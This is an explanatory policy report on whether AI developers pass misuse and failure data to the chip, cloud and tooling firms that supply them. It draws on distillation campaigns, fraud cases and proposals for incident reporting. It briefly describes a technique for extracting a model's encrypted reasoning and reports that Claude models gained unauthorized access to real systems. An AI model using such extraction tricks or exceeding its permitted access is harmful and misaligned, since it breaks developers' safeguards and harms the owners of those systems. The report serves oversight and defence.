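# Do frontier AI developers share misuse and failure data with their compute and tooling suppliers?

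## Who supplies whom in AI, and what each firm can see

Frontier model developers, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They depend on other firms for chips, data centers and a good deal of software, and they make some of their sales through other firms' cloud platforms. Once a model is on sale, its developer learns things that tests before release did not show, such as which customers use the model for fraud or hacking, how they get around its safeguards, and where the whole system breaks. Some of this would be useful to the developer's suppliers, but it is hard to establish whether they hear about it, because firms settle most such matters in private.

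A supplier does not need a report of something it can already see, so this section describes who the firms are and what each can find out on its own.

### From chip to user

Claude, Anthropic's family of models, reaches users through a supply chain that includes most of the industry. The chain begins with chip makers such as Nvidia. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Nvidia's processors, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's tensor processing units, or TPUs (Anthropic, 2026). Compute providers put such chips in data centers and rent them out. Anthropic's providers include SpaceX, the rocket company, which also trains the Grok models. Some compute providers sell a full cloud service, in which their own software handles storage, networking and logins. Others rent "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which the customer runs nearly everything itself, so the provider can observe less.

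Tooling providers supply the software that developers build on. Nvidia is a tooling provider as well as a chip supplier, since programs for its chips normally go through its CUDA toolkit, which includes a compiler. Many tools are open-source code that developers download and run themselves, so the tools' makers learn nothing about how they perform unless someone tells them. A hosted monitoring service, by contrast, receives the developer's logs as part of its normal operation.

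Anthropic, the developer, comes next. After it comes the model host, a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The host sells access to the model under its own customer accounts. Application makers, such as Cognition, which sells autonomous software engineers, build products on the model. Users, such as the payments company Stripe, come last.

Real arrangements skip some of these steps and merge others. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort them into "deployment configurations" according to who develops the model, who hosts it and who builds the application, and ask which firm holds the usage data in each. With ChatGPT, OpenAI fills all three roles. Mistral, a French developer, made Mistral Large, but Microsoft hosted it on its Azure cloud and sold access to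 application makers. Duolingo built Duolingo Max on OpenAI's GPT-4, so both Duolingo and the model's host received what learners typed. When a developer publishes a model's weights, an application maker can host the model itself on rented servers, or an individual can run it at home.

In each of these configurations, the usage data goes to whoever runs the application and whoever runs the model. Training a model does not by itself let a firm see how it is used. Developers know a lot about misuse because they usually host their own models, and they may know very little about it when they don't.

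Here, "upstream" means toward a firm's suppliers and "downstream" means toward its customers and users. Nvidia is upstream of Anthropic, and Cognition is downstream. Amazon is both, since it rents servers to Anthropic and resells Anthropic's model. Other texts often use the terms differently. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) draws the industry as a directed graph of models and datasets and leaves compute to future work, so the maker of the base model is upstream. Policy texts often use the terms this way too, and the EU's AI Act uses "downstream provider" for a firm that builds someone's model into its own system. In that literature, "upstream provider" usually means a company like Anthropic.

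### Misuse data and failure data

Misuse data is what a developer knows about people using its model to do harm or break its rules. Some of it identifies those people, such as account names, email addresses and payment cards. Some describes their methods, such as wording that gets past the model's safeguards. The most useful part for a supplier is probably the technical indicators, which are traces, such as an internet address or a payment pattern, that another firm can use to recognize the same actor. A cloud company can search its customer records for an internet address, but it can do much less with a prompt unless it also hosts the model.

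Failure data is what a developer knows about its system going wrong without a hostile user. If a chip occasionally gets a multiplication wrong without raising an error, the chip maker and every other customer with the same part would want to know. A compiler bug concerns the people who maintain the compiler. Failure data also includes security breaches, because the intruder is attacking the system rather than using the model as a customer would. A compute provider would want to know about any intruder who came through its network or could move into it.

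Data on most harmful model behavior has no such use for suppliers. If a chatbot invents a court case or flatters someone into a bad decision, neither Nvidia nor the company that owns the server can fix it. The developer has to fix it through training and safeguards, which it controls.

There are exceptions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* includes a notice that on July 30, 2026, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These incidents were both harmful model behavior and security breaches for the systems' owners. It is also sometimes impossible to tell who could use information about a failure when it happens, though it is easy afterward. A model that suddenly gives worse answers may have a flaw from training, or it may be running on a faulty chip or through a faulty compiler,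 and the developer might need the supplier's help to find out which.

### One fraud ring, two arrangements

Suppose six people send fake invoices to small companies, using Claude to write the emails and answer victims' replies. They spread the work over forty accounts to avoid notice, paying with a few stolen cards and connecting from the same few internet addresses. This example is invented, but Anthropic lists fraud among the abuses it has found and warns that the most sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts.

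In the first arrangement the ring signs up with Anthropic directly, and Anthropic runs the model on servers it rents from a compute provider.

Anthropic collects the forty email addresses, and Anthropic and its card processor handle the stolen cards. The compute provider's customer is Anthropic, so it receives Anthropic's payments and has no list of Anthropic's customers. The prompts travel encrypted to software that Anthropic controls, which decrypts them, runs the model and can store the text. This software runs on the compute provider's hardware, so the provider could in principle try to extract the text from a machine's memory. That would be spying on its own customer, and some chips have features meant to prevent it.

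What the compute provider can log from network traffic depends on where users' connections arrive. If they arrive directly on the provider's network, it can log the ring's internet addresses and the timing and size of each exchange. If Anthropic takes in the connections elsewhere and forwards the work, the provider can log only traffic between Anthropic's own machines. Stein and colleagues mention that OpenAI may rent servers "behind the scenes" but do not discuss what the servers' owner can observe. Firms rarely publish the network layouts and contracts that determine this.

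So Anthropic can see all forty accounts together. Each looks unremarkable on its own, but with their shared cards and addresses they look like a fraud ring, and Anthropic can close them. The compute provider learns nothing of this unless Anthropic passes it on. How useful the information would be depends on the provider's other business. A provider with a few very large customers has little use for a fraudster's internet address, but a general-purpose cloud has much more, because it may be renting the same ring the server for its fake invoicing site.

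In the second arrangement, the ring buys the same model through Bedrock, so the forty accounts are AWS accounts. AWS, rather than the model's developer, now takes the card payments and receives the connections, and it can also see what else those accounts rent. The model runs in accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, and AWS gives model providers no access to them.

According to the European cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS also keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days and scans it automatically. AWS staff may read what the scan flags, but AWS does not share the retained text with the developer. If AWS suspects a violation, it can email the account holder with questions and suspend anyone who fails to comply or does not answer. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* also states that the text stays in AWS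 for Bedrock customers and in Google's cloud for customers of Google's equivalent platform.

On Bedrock, the supplier, Amazon, knows more than the developer, Anthropic. This is an example of information asymmetry, in which one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. Amazon would therefore have to inform Anthropic, although people who ask whether developers inform their suppliers tend to assume that the developer has the information.

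According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers, including Anthropic, make human review a condition of access to their models. Amazon conducts the review, and the developer receives none of the content. AWS does not retain prompts for older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, so if someone misused one of those, neither company would have a stored record of the text.

What each firm can see depends on policy rather than technology. When Fable 5 first went on sale in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would hold them for 30 days with human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) collected the complaints. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock's whole value was its neutral position between customers and model makers, and a German practitioner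 called the change a deal breaker. Three days after launch, Anthropic had AWS withdraw the model because of an unrelated US export control directive. AWS has since labeled the setting "legacy", and choosing it no longer sends data to anyone, so Anthropic can no longer see the prompts.

AWS might tell Anthropic about the ring in some other form. An April 2026 version of AWS's help page *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed the company to share anonymized classifier metrics, roughly counts of how often its filters had been triggered, with model developers. The later European text has no such line, but that is poor evidence that the practice has ended. Such metrics would not name the forty accounts anyway. The two companies' security teams could also talk by phone, which would leave no public trace.

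When Microsoft sells Claude through its Foundry platform, Microsoft and Anthropic see different information about the customer. Anthropic "operates the inference and is the data processor", according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Microsoft handles the identity checks, billing and programming interface, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn that draws on Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft would therefore know who the fraudsters claimed to be and how they paid, while Anthropic would know what they typed. Even when the model runs on Azure hardware, automatic safeguards can send flagged text to Anthropic's trust and safety staff, as InfoQ (2026) reported.

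| What the ring leaves behind | Anthropic's own service, rented servers | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Anthropic | AWS | Microsoft |
| Payments | Anthropic and its card processor | AWS | Microsoft |
| Prompts and outputs | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic |
| Network traffic | Anthropic, and in some layouts the compute provider | AWS | Microsoft, which runs the interface; Anthropic's view is unclear |

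A careful ring would split its accounts across all three routes. With thirteen or fourteen accounts on each, no company would see the full set, and detection methods that link accounts would have fewer to work with.

Large corporate customers are getting another variant, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's automated systems look for misuse, but the stored text can stay in the customer's own cloud account, and alerts go to the customer's security team. If a criminal ring misused a bank's stolen login, the bank would get the alert, and nobody at Anthropic would need to read the stored text.

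### Suppliers that are also rivals

One company can also fill several roles in the supply chain. Amazon designs the Trainium chips that Anthropic trains on, is its main cloud provider, resells Claude through Bedrock, owns a large stake in Anthropic and trains models of its own. Google's position is much the same, with TPUs as its chips and Gemini as its competing model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes that the two companies would hold after Anthropic's planned share offering. Their shares generally carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the offering, describes the holders of this non-voting class as "primarily strategic business partners".

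Microsoft rents computing capacity to Anthropic, resells Claude alongside OpenAI's models, and trains models of its own. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft and Nvidia among Anthropic's backers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts the total Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft for compute at $269 billion or more.

SpaceX has fewer roles but competes more directly with Anthropic. Its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), describes training Grok 5 at the Colossus II data center while renting capacity at Colossus and Colossus II to Anthropic, so the competing models share a site. In August 2026 SpaceX also completed its purchase of Cursor (2026), whose coding application competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. There is no public sign that SpaceX owns any of Anthropic, but it depends heavily on Anthropic's money. Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter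 revenue, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google also rents from SpaceX, and *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two tenants together bring in more than half of what SpaceX earns.

A developer's supplier may therefore also be its shareholder, distributor and competitor, which affects what the developer will want to tell it about a failure. These overlapping roles also make it hard to say what Amazon knows, because outsiders cannot tell whether the Amazon staff who review flagged prompts on Bedrock and those who rent training servers to Anthropic share information with each other.

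Outsiders have trouble even counting these relationships. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with that year's US securities filings by its suppliers, investors and hosts in *Adding it Up*. It found eighteen ties, and in only four of them (Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX) did each side name the other. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a network and cloud company. Akamai disclosed the deal, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai. Since a prospectus can omit a commitment that large, the lack of a public trace of safety notices between such firms is weak evidence that nobody sends them.

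## Three views on who should be told about misuse and failures

People who work on AI policy disagree about who should be told about misuse and failures. Some want developers to tell compute providers, because those providers can cut off a model's computing power. The developers' industry body prefers voluntary exchange among the few teams that can use the information. Others want developers to report to a public authority or a neutral center, which would pass on whatever other firms need.

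### Tell the compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for involving compute providers. It argues that regulators mostly have to rely on what developers tell them, and that developers have growing reasons to mislead them. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, which only a few companies can supply, so a government that enlists those companies can monitor nearly every frontier developer. Governments already rely on airlines in a similar way to check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some of them, and on banks to keep records and stop suspicious transfers.

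The authors would give compute providers legal duties in four roles, and they assess how far each was feasible with 2024 technology.

| Role | What the compute provider would do | Feasibility according to Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guard buildings, hardware and networks against theft and tampering | Good enough against opportunists, but not against well-funded, persistent experts |
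| Record keeper | Keep usage and billing records, so that investigators can trace an incident to a customer | High, since providers already keep most of these records |
| Verifier | Check who the customer is, what kind of job it is running and how much compute the job uses | Likely for very large jobs; impossible for details such as the training data, unless the provider looks at the customer's code or data |
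| Enforcer | Cut off customers that break the rules | Easy for a whole account; impossible for one particular model without looking at code or data |

A provider can verify a good deal about a job without reading the customer's data. Training keeps the chips steadily busy and sends heavy traffic between servers, while a model answering users' requests tends to work in bursts. The number of chips and the hours they run also set an upper limit on the computation a job could have used. Heim and colleagues think it would be hard for a developer to hide a training run by splitting it among several providers. Each generation of models has usually needed about ten times the compute of the last, so staying under a threshold set just above today's models would take more than ten large providers.

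Most of the information in this scheme goes from the provider to the regulator. The developer tells the provider fairly little, perhaps what a large job is for, or that it has notified the government as the law requires. But a weakness in the provider's role as enforcer is a good argument for telling it more. One example in the paper is an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, which the provider might have to disable. The provider cannot pick out that system among its customer's jobs, and cutting off the whole account of a company like Anthropic would take Claude away from everyone it serves from those machines. To stop only the dangerous system, the provider needs someone to identify it, and the developer is the most likely to know which one it is.

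*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) comes closer to a duty to inform. The paper covers how a developer should restrict or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. An appendix proposes that developers, regulators and compute providers write a shared playbook for such incidents. For each kind of incident, the playbook would list what each party can find out and do, what it is responsible or liable for, how the parties make decisions, and when they must inform each other. The appendix draws heavily on Heim's then unpublished work, so the two papers are not independent support for the idea.

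The playbook would matter most when the developer has lost control of the model. If someone steals the weights and runs them on rented servers, the developer cannot revoke the thief's access, but the compute provider can shut the servers down. The developer knows what the model can do and perhaps how to recognize it, and the provider knows who is renting what. O'Brien and colleagues would also have providers check the identity of large new customers, such as one renting more than 1,000 chips for three months, and keep a direct line to the police.

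They also give reasons why a developer might not want to act alone. Withdrawing a model breaks customers' products, drives some customers to competitors and may bring lawsuits, while a less careful rival keeps selling. A developer weighing these consequences may wait too long, though waiting would presumably be harder if its compute provider already knew of the danger.

The proposals have gaps. Heim and colleagues leave out services that sell access to ready-made models, so their scheme doesn't cover a model host such as Amazon Bedrock, which can see far more than a provider that only rents out machines. They also concede that a provider may collude with a developer if the two are the same company, as at Google, or have close financial ties, as Amazon and Anthropic do. For such cases they suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections. Their case study was a US executive order on AI,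 which President Trump revoked in January 2025. O'Brien and colleagues want compute providers involved, but don't mention them among the examples of who is alerted in their hypothetical incident, where the developer notifies its customers, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, an industry forum and any AI regulator.

### Share a little, with firms that can use it

Developers make the case for restraint in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its argument depends on distinguishing three activities that people often treat as one.

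Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge, usually voluntary, in which everyone both gives and receives. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority of an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law or agreement requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and repairing the system, which the developer's own technical, legal and security staff normally lead. In the invoice fraud case, giving a cloud company the fraudsters' payment pattern would be information sharing, notifying a state agency would be incident reporting, and closing the forty accounts would be incident response.

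The Frontier Model Forum says that each activity needs its own rules, and that a single set would probably undermine all three. Sharing depends on trust, because a company will describe an embarrassing weakness to its competitors only if it expects to hear about theirs, and only if the admission will not lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a lost sale. If taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a legal duty to report, companies will "rationally limit what they share". The public would then lose the early warnings and gain very little, because the minor incidents and near misses that firms discuss informally mostly fall below the threshold for a formal report.

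The Forum also worries about noise, by which it means information that arrives "without context, prioritization, or clear relevance to the recipient's decision-making". A security team that receives a thousand such items a week may well miss the one that matters. Deadlines can make this worse if they force a developer to report before it knows what went wrong. The Forum's remedy is to share only certain kinds of information, with the teams building defenses against the relevant risks, and to let recipients use it only for safety and security.

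None of this rules out telling a supplier, but anyone who wants a supplier told would have to name the information and explain what the supplier would do with it. The Forum plans to bring in more frontier developers and to explore sharing with governments, but it has announced no such plan for chip makers or cloud companies. Amazon and Microsoft, which provide compute, are members, but the Forum describes its members as organizations at the frontier of AI development. SpaceX and Nvidia are not members.

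The Forum's members would bear most of the burden of any reporting duty, so they have an obvious interest in keeping such duties narrow. Their points about noise and liability may still be right. But the Forum also warns that information can fail to reach those who most need it because nobody has given them the job of receiving it. A compute provider could cite that warning to argue that it should be told about misuse and failures.

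Customers also have reasons to want little shared. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that organizations in regulated industries often demand assurance that an AI company's staff cannot access their data. One way to provide it is confidential computing, in which a chip processes data in a sealed area with encrypted memory and issues a cryptographic proof of which code is running there. Even the cloud company's administrators cannot look inside. A hospital that has paid for this would be annoyed to learn that the developer was sending the cloud company details of the hospital's account by another route. The complaints when Bedrock customers had to let Anthropic store their prompts suggest that other customers would object to such sharing too.

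Removing names does not fully protect privacy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from pseudonymized or aggregated data. Still, the privacy argument is much stronger against some disclosures than others. An email address identifies a person, and a payment pattern might, but a description of a compiler bug normally identifies nobody.

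The better confidential computing hides a customer's work from the compute provider, the more the provider depends on someone telling it about misuse. Heim and colleagues hope that the same technology will eventually let a developer prove facts about a computing job, such as what data went into it, without revealing the data. Regulators could then check more about these jobs, even though cloud companies would see less of them.

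### Report to a public or neutral body

Telling suppliers one at a time, or sharing within a club, may miss incidents whose signs are spread across several companies. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a cloud provider, a developer, a partner company and an application maker may each hold only some of the signs of a single incident. If the fraud ring split its accounts across three sales routes, a central body that heard from all three companies might connect the accounts.

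Automatic monitoring also misses a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. The problem may grow as AI agents do more on other people's systems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that many compute providers and deployers already monitor their own systems but might not see agents' effects further downstream. If an agent deletes someone's files, that person may be the only one who knows, and probably wouldn't think to tell the company that owns the servers.

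Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Better sharing of information and incidents ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. These rankings are the opinions of a small group, 14 of whom attended the workshop that refined and scored the ideas. Still, the reasoning is easy to follow, since a handful of developers hold most of the relevant knowledge and face the same spies, thieves and abusive users. When one of them discovers an attack, the others often don't learn about it until they are attacked too. Models also change so fast that a warning can be out of date within months.

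Gekker and colleagues mainly propose an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, for AI. Banks, energy companies and health care firms already have such centers, which are membership bodies that collect warnings and send them to those who can use them. An AI version could collect reports of incidents and near misses, remove proprietary details and set rules for who may see what. Ideally, it would have a safe harbor, a legal promise that information shared in good faith will not be used against the firm that shared it. Gekker and colleagues regard the Forum as a partial start, with too few participants, too little depth on security and no structured way to share information during live operations.

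Whether a supplier would hear anything from such a center depends on who can join. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists five developers, four national security agencies, and the data center operators AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle, but not Nvidia or any maker of compilers or serving software. The White House's AI Action Plan also called for an AI ISAC, but *AI Integrity* objects that the plan's version covers the critical infrastructure sectors that use AI and leaves out the companies that develop it. The paper also calls for an explicit antitrust safe harbor, because existing protections for sharing cyber threat information may not cover attacks specific to machine learning, such as poisoned training data.

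*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes compulsory reporting, whereas an ISAC can be voluntary. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case" containing claims about the system's safety. Any later event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The paper models its proposal on nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences. Defining incidents by the developer's own claims is clever, but it would also tempt developers to claim as little as possible.

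*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a milder case for reports to government. They can reveal harms that regulators did not anticipate, and they cost a company money only when an event occurs. The cost depends on which events must be reported. Sidhu and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute over whether to require reports only of serious harm or of every incident and near miss. The broader rule would catch small harms that add up, but it would also create more reports to review.

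Under a 24-hour rule, the developer reports to the agency first, and the compute provider finds out only if the agency decides to tell it. Officials may have reasons not to. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what government AI safety institutes should tell their counterparts abroad. It recommends sharing some information by default, deciding case by case on some, and sharing the rest only where trust is strong, because sharing can leak dangerous capabilities or damage relations with the companies. An agency with these worries about a friendly government would probably have them about a cloud company too, especially one that competes with the developer that filed the report.

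The United States has begun to build something similar. In July 2026 the government said it would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services to share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). On the day that report appeared, Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argued for an "AI threat fusion center". By November the White House also had an AI task force, but CISA was not on it. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could have trouble working with the operators of critical infrastructure.

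### Where the views fit together

These positions are easier to combine than their advocates' emphasis suggests. The Frontier Model Forum calls sharing, reporting and response complementary. A voluntary ISAC would fit what the Forum calls information sharing, but with more members and government participation. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical incident, the developer alerts the Frontier Model Forum, and in Heim and colleagues' scheme, compute providers answer to regulators. After a serious break-in, a developer could warn its rivals about the method, file a report with the government and ask its compute provider to isolate some machines.

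Gekker and colleagues suggest that a center might require members to report incidents in exchange for its benefits, so that they couldn't receive warnings without contributing any. If those reports also went to a regulator, the requirement would create the kind of link between sharing and reporting that the Forum warns against. A safe harbor might resolve this conflict, but only if companies' lawyers trusted it.

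All three positions also leave out some of the information that suppliers could use most easily. The Forum's agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, so six people sending fake invoices would probably fall outside it. They would also fall outside Heim and colleagues' scheme, which covers customers big enough to train or run a frontier model. Yet a general-purpose cloud provider could search its records for the ring's payment pattern the same day. Hardware faults don't fit well either, because a faulty chip is neither a threat actor nor a dangerous capability, and the developer would presumably just call the manufacturer.

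### Four questions that divide them

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts, starting with whether developers already share useful data. If their security teams routinely call their cloud providers about important problems, a new duty would mostly add paperwork. Gekker and colleagues believe companies learn about attacks in isolation, while the Forum says its first year of sharing led to concrete security improvements at member firms. Both are talking mainly about what developers tell each other, so neither claim shows what developers tell suppliers.

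People also disagree about whether a supplier could act on the information. The case for telling compute providers depends on whether they can do something more precise than cut off a whole account. Where they cannot, the Forum's preference for narrow sharing looks sensible. A supplier's ability to act precisely surely varies with who else it serves.

Firms may not share this information voluntarily. The Forum is counting on its members to tell each other things because they want information in return. That may work among developers with similar problems, but it is less clear what a developer gains by telling its chip supplier about a failure, particularly when the supplier also trains a competing model. O'Brien and colleagues' list of the disadvantages of admitting a problem suggests that some firms will keep quiet unless a law or contract requires them to share.

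The last question is whether duties to disclose have worked in other industries. Advocates of compulsory reporting point to nuclear power and aviation, and the Forum also looks to those industries for lessons, including what to avoid. For suppliers, the useful comparison is with cases where the maker of a faulty part learned of a failure because a law or contract required it to be told, and then fixed the part.

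## Which misuse data developers pass to suppliers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the clearest public statement that a developer gives misuse data to cloud companies. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, and developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of covertly distilling Claude on an industrial scale.

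### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which open many accounts and resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to spot.

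The proxy services spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and third-party cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it, possibly on a platform where Anthropic cannot see who the customer is. As with the invoice fraudsters, someone has to compare accounts across these services to link them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. A cloud platform that resells Claude could look for the same payment methods among its own customers.

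Anthropic wrote that it was sharing technical indicators with "other AI labs, cloud providers, and relevant authorities". It did not name the cloud providers or say what the indicators were, how many it sent or what the recipients did with them. The cloud providers are probably Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell Claude and so have accounts they could search for the indicators.

Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses and request metadata. In some cases, "industry partners" also confirmed to Anthropic that they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Those partners could have been cloud companies or rival developers.

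The campaigns have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report, describes distillation by seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's campaign was the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and when Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. The chapter on distillation names no recipients of indicators, and cloud providers do not come up as they did in February. The sharing may have continued, since Anthropic says in the introduction that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

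Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), warned about the same activity that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which lists cloud providers among the routes that distillers use. The distillers switch automatically to another route when one blocks them, and some of their intermediaries hide details about the user. The agencies urge American AI companies to "correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms, and API aggregators" (services that offer many companies' models through one interface). The advice suggests that the agencies thought these businesses shared too little information with each other, although official advisories also tend to recommend things that careful companies already do.

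OpenAI's latest case involved a flaw that mainly concerned other developers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the operators extracted its models' protected reasoning, the working a model does before it answers, without breaking the encryption. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, explains that they copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI shut the campaign down. It linked a core cluster of the activity to Moonshot but published no technical evidence for this.

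OpenAI said that other companies' models had the same weakness and that it had shared information with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing the flaw with such groups was sensible, and Anthropic describes DeepSeek and Moonshot using much the same trick on Claude. A cloud company could have made more use of the list of 15,000 users, but Johnson doesn't mention one among the recipients.

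Google is in a different position because it runs its own cloud. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy its abilities in languages other than English. Google's systems detected the attack as it happened. When Google finds misuse, it disables the "projects and accounts" involved, which it can do without an outside supplier. It published these findings on Google Cloud's blog, so its misuse investigators and its cloud business are evidently in touch. Google also says it shares "best practices" with the industry, but general advice is much less useful to another cloud company than a list of addresses to search for.

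### Named recipients and "industry partners"

Anthropic's September report also covers hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, and biological and weapons research. It is unusually specific about who received information in one fraud case. A studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played about three in four of the personas presented as singles. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio also designed the apps to hide some features during Apple's and Google's app store reviews. Anthropic gave Apple and Google details of this tactic and the identities the studio used to publish the apps.

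Google supplies Anthropic, but here it received the data as the owner of an app store. The studio's servers also ran on Google Cloud. Anthropic published the servers' address, so Google Cloud could act on it, but it is unclear whether Anthropic had already told Google's cloud staff privately.

In other cases the descriptions of recipients are vaguer, even where a cloud company could obviously have helped.

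| Case in Anthropic's September report | Infrastructure the actors used | Who received information |
|---|---|---|
| Fake dating apps | Servers on Google Cloud | Apple, Google and other AI labs |
| Data theft and extortion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Ten rented AWS machines, in one member's operation | Government authorities, "industry partners" and victims |
| Russian state-media propaganda | Telegram channels and news sites | "Industry and research partners" |
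| Covert AI platform for virus researchers | Relay servers in the United States | "Partners", affected AI labs and government authorities |

In the ShinyHunters case, a French-speaking criminal used the ten AWS machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. AWS could have shut the machines down and checked what else the customer was renting. AWS is also Anthropic's main cloud provider, so their security teams presumably know how to reach each other. Anthropic may well have included AWS among its "industry partners", but this is unclear from the report.

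In the virus research case, some partners went beyond receiving warnings and helped Anthropic take down relay networks that hid users' locations. Companies able to do this probably host servers or carry internet traffic, though Anthropic doesn't identify them. The operator regained access within days. Some of the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention, which means their prompts were not stored. Anthropic would have had little misuse data from those users to pass on.

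Tooling providers appear in the report mainly because criminals attack the software around AI models. Several groups broke into services that used LiteLLM, an open-source program for connecting applications to many different models, and stole the access keys stored there. Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, after tricking one vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys. The companies that had lost keys needed to hear about this first. LiteLLM's maintainers would also want to know if the program made such attacks easier, but Anthropic does not mention telling them. It blames how the services set up the program, so there may have been nothing for the maintainers to fix.

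Anthropic publishes many technical indicators, including internet addresses and domain names, at the end of its case studies. A supplier can use these without any private arrangement, but they may come too late. The dating apps' internet address dates from April, but the report dates from September, by which time a criminal could have rented a different server. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's standing description of its work, lists governments, threat intelligence partners and the public as recipients "when relevant". It doesn't list suppliers separately, although a cloud company's security team could be a threat intelligence partner.

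Organizations other than suppliers are often the best recipients of misuse data. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes scammers who reached their victims through social media advertisements, text messages and fake job offers. Social networks and phone companies could do more about these scams than the firm that owns OpenAI's servers.

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft, its main compute provider at the time, announced that they had found five state-linked hacking groups using OpenAI's models and had closed the groups' accounts. But Microsoft has a large team that tracks such groups, so it may have told OpenAI more than OpenAI told it.

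More recently, Anthropic found Russian hackers using Claude in an operation that redirected hotel guests' WiFi traffic and sent them malware. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had published a report on the technique in July 2026. The two companies might have exchanged data, or Microsoft might have discovered the attacks independently, since the same hackers were also breaking into Microsoft 365 email accounts.

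### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has a standing arrangement for sharing misuse data, though its members take part as developers rather than as suppliers. Before that, the Forum sometimes helped researchers at one company warn their counterparts at others, for instance when Anthropic published ways of getting past models' safeguards. All the members then signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three categories of information, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* still lists. Some would be much more useful to a compute provider than others.

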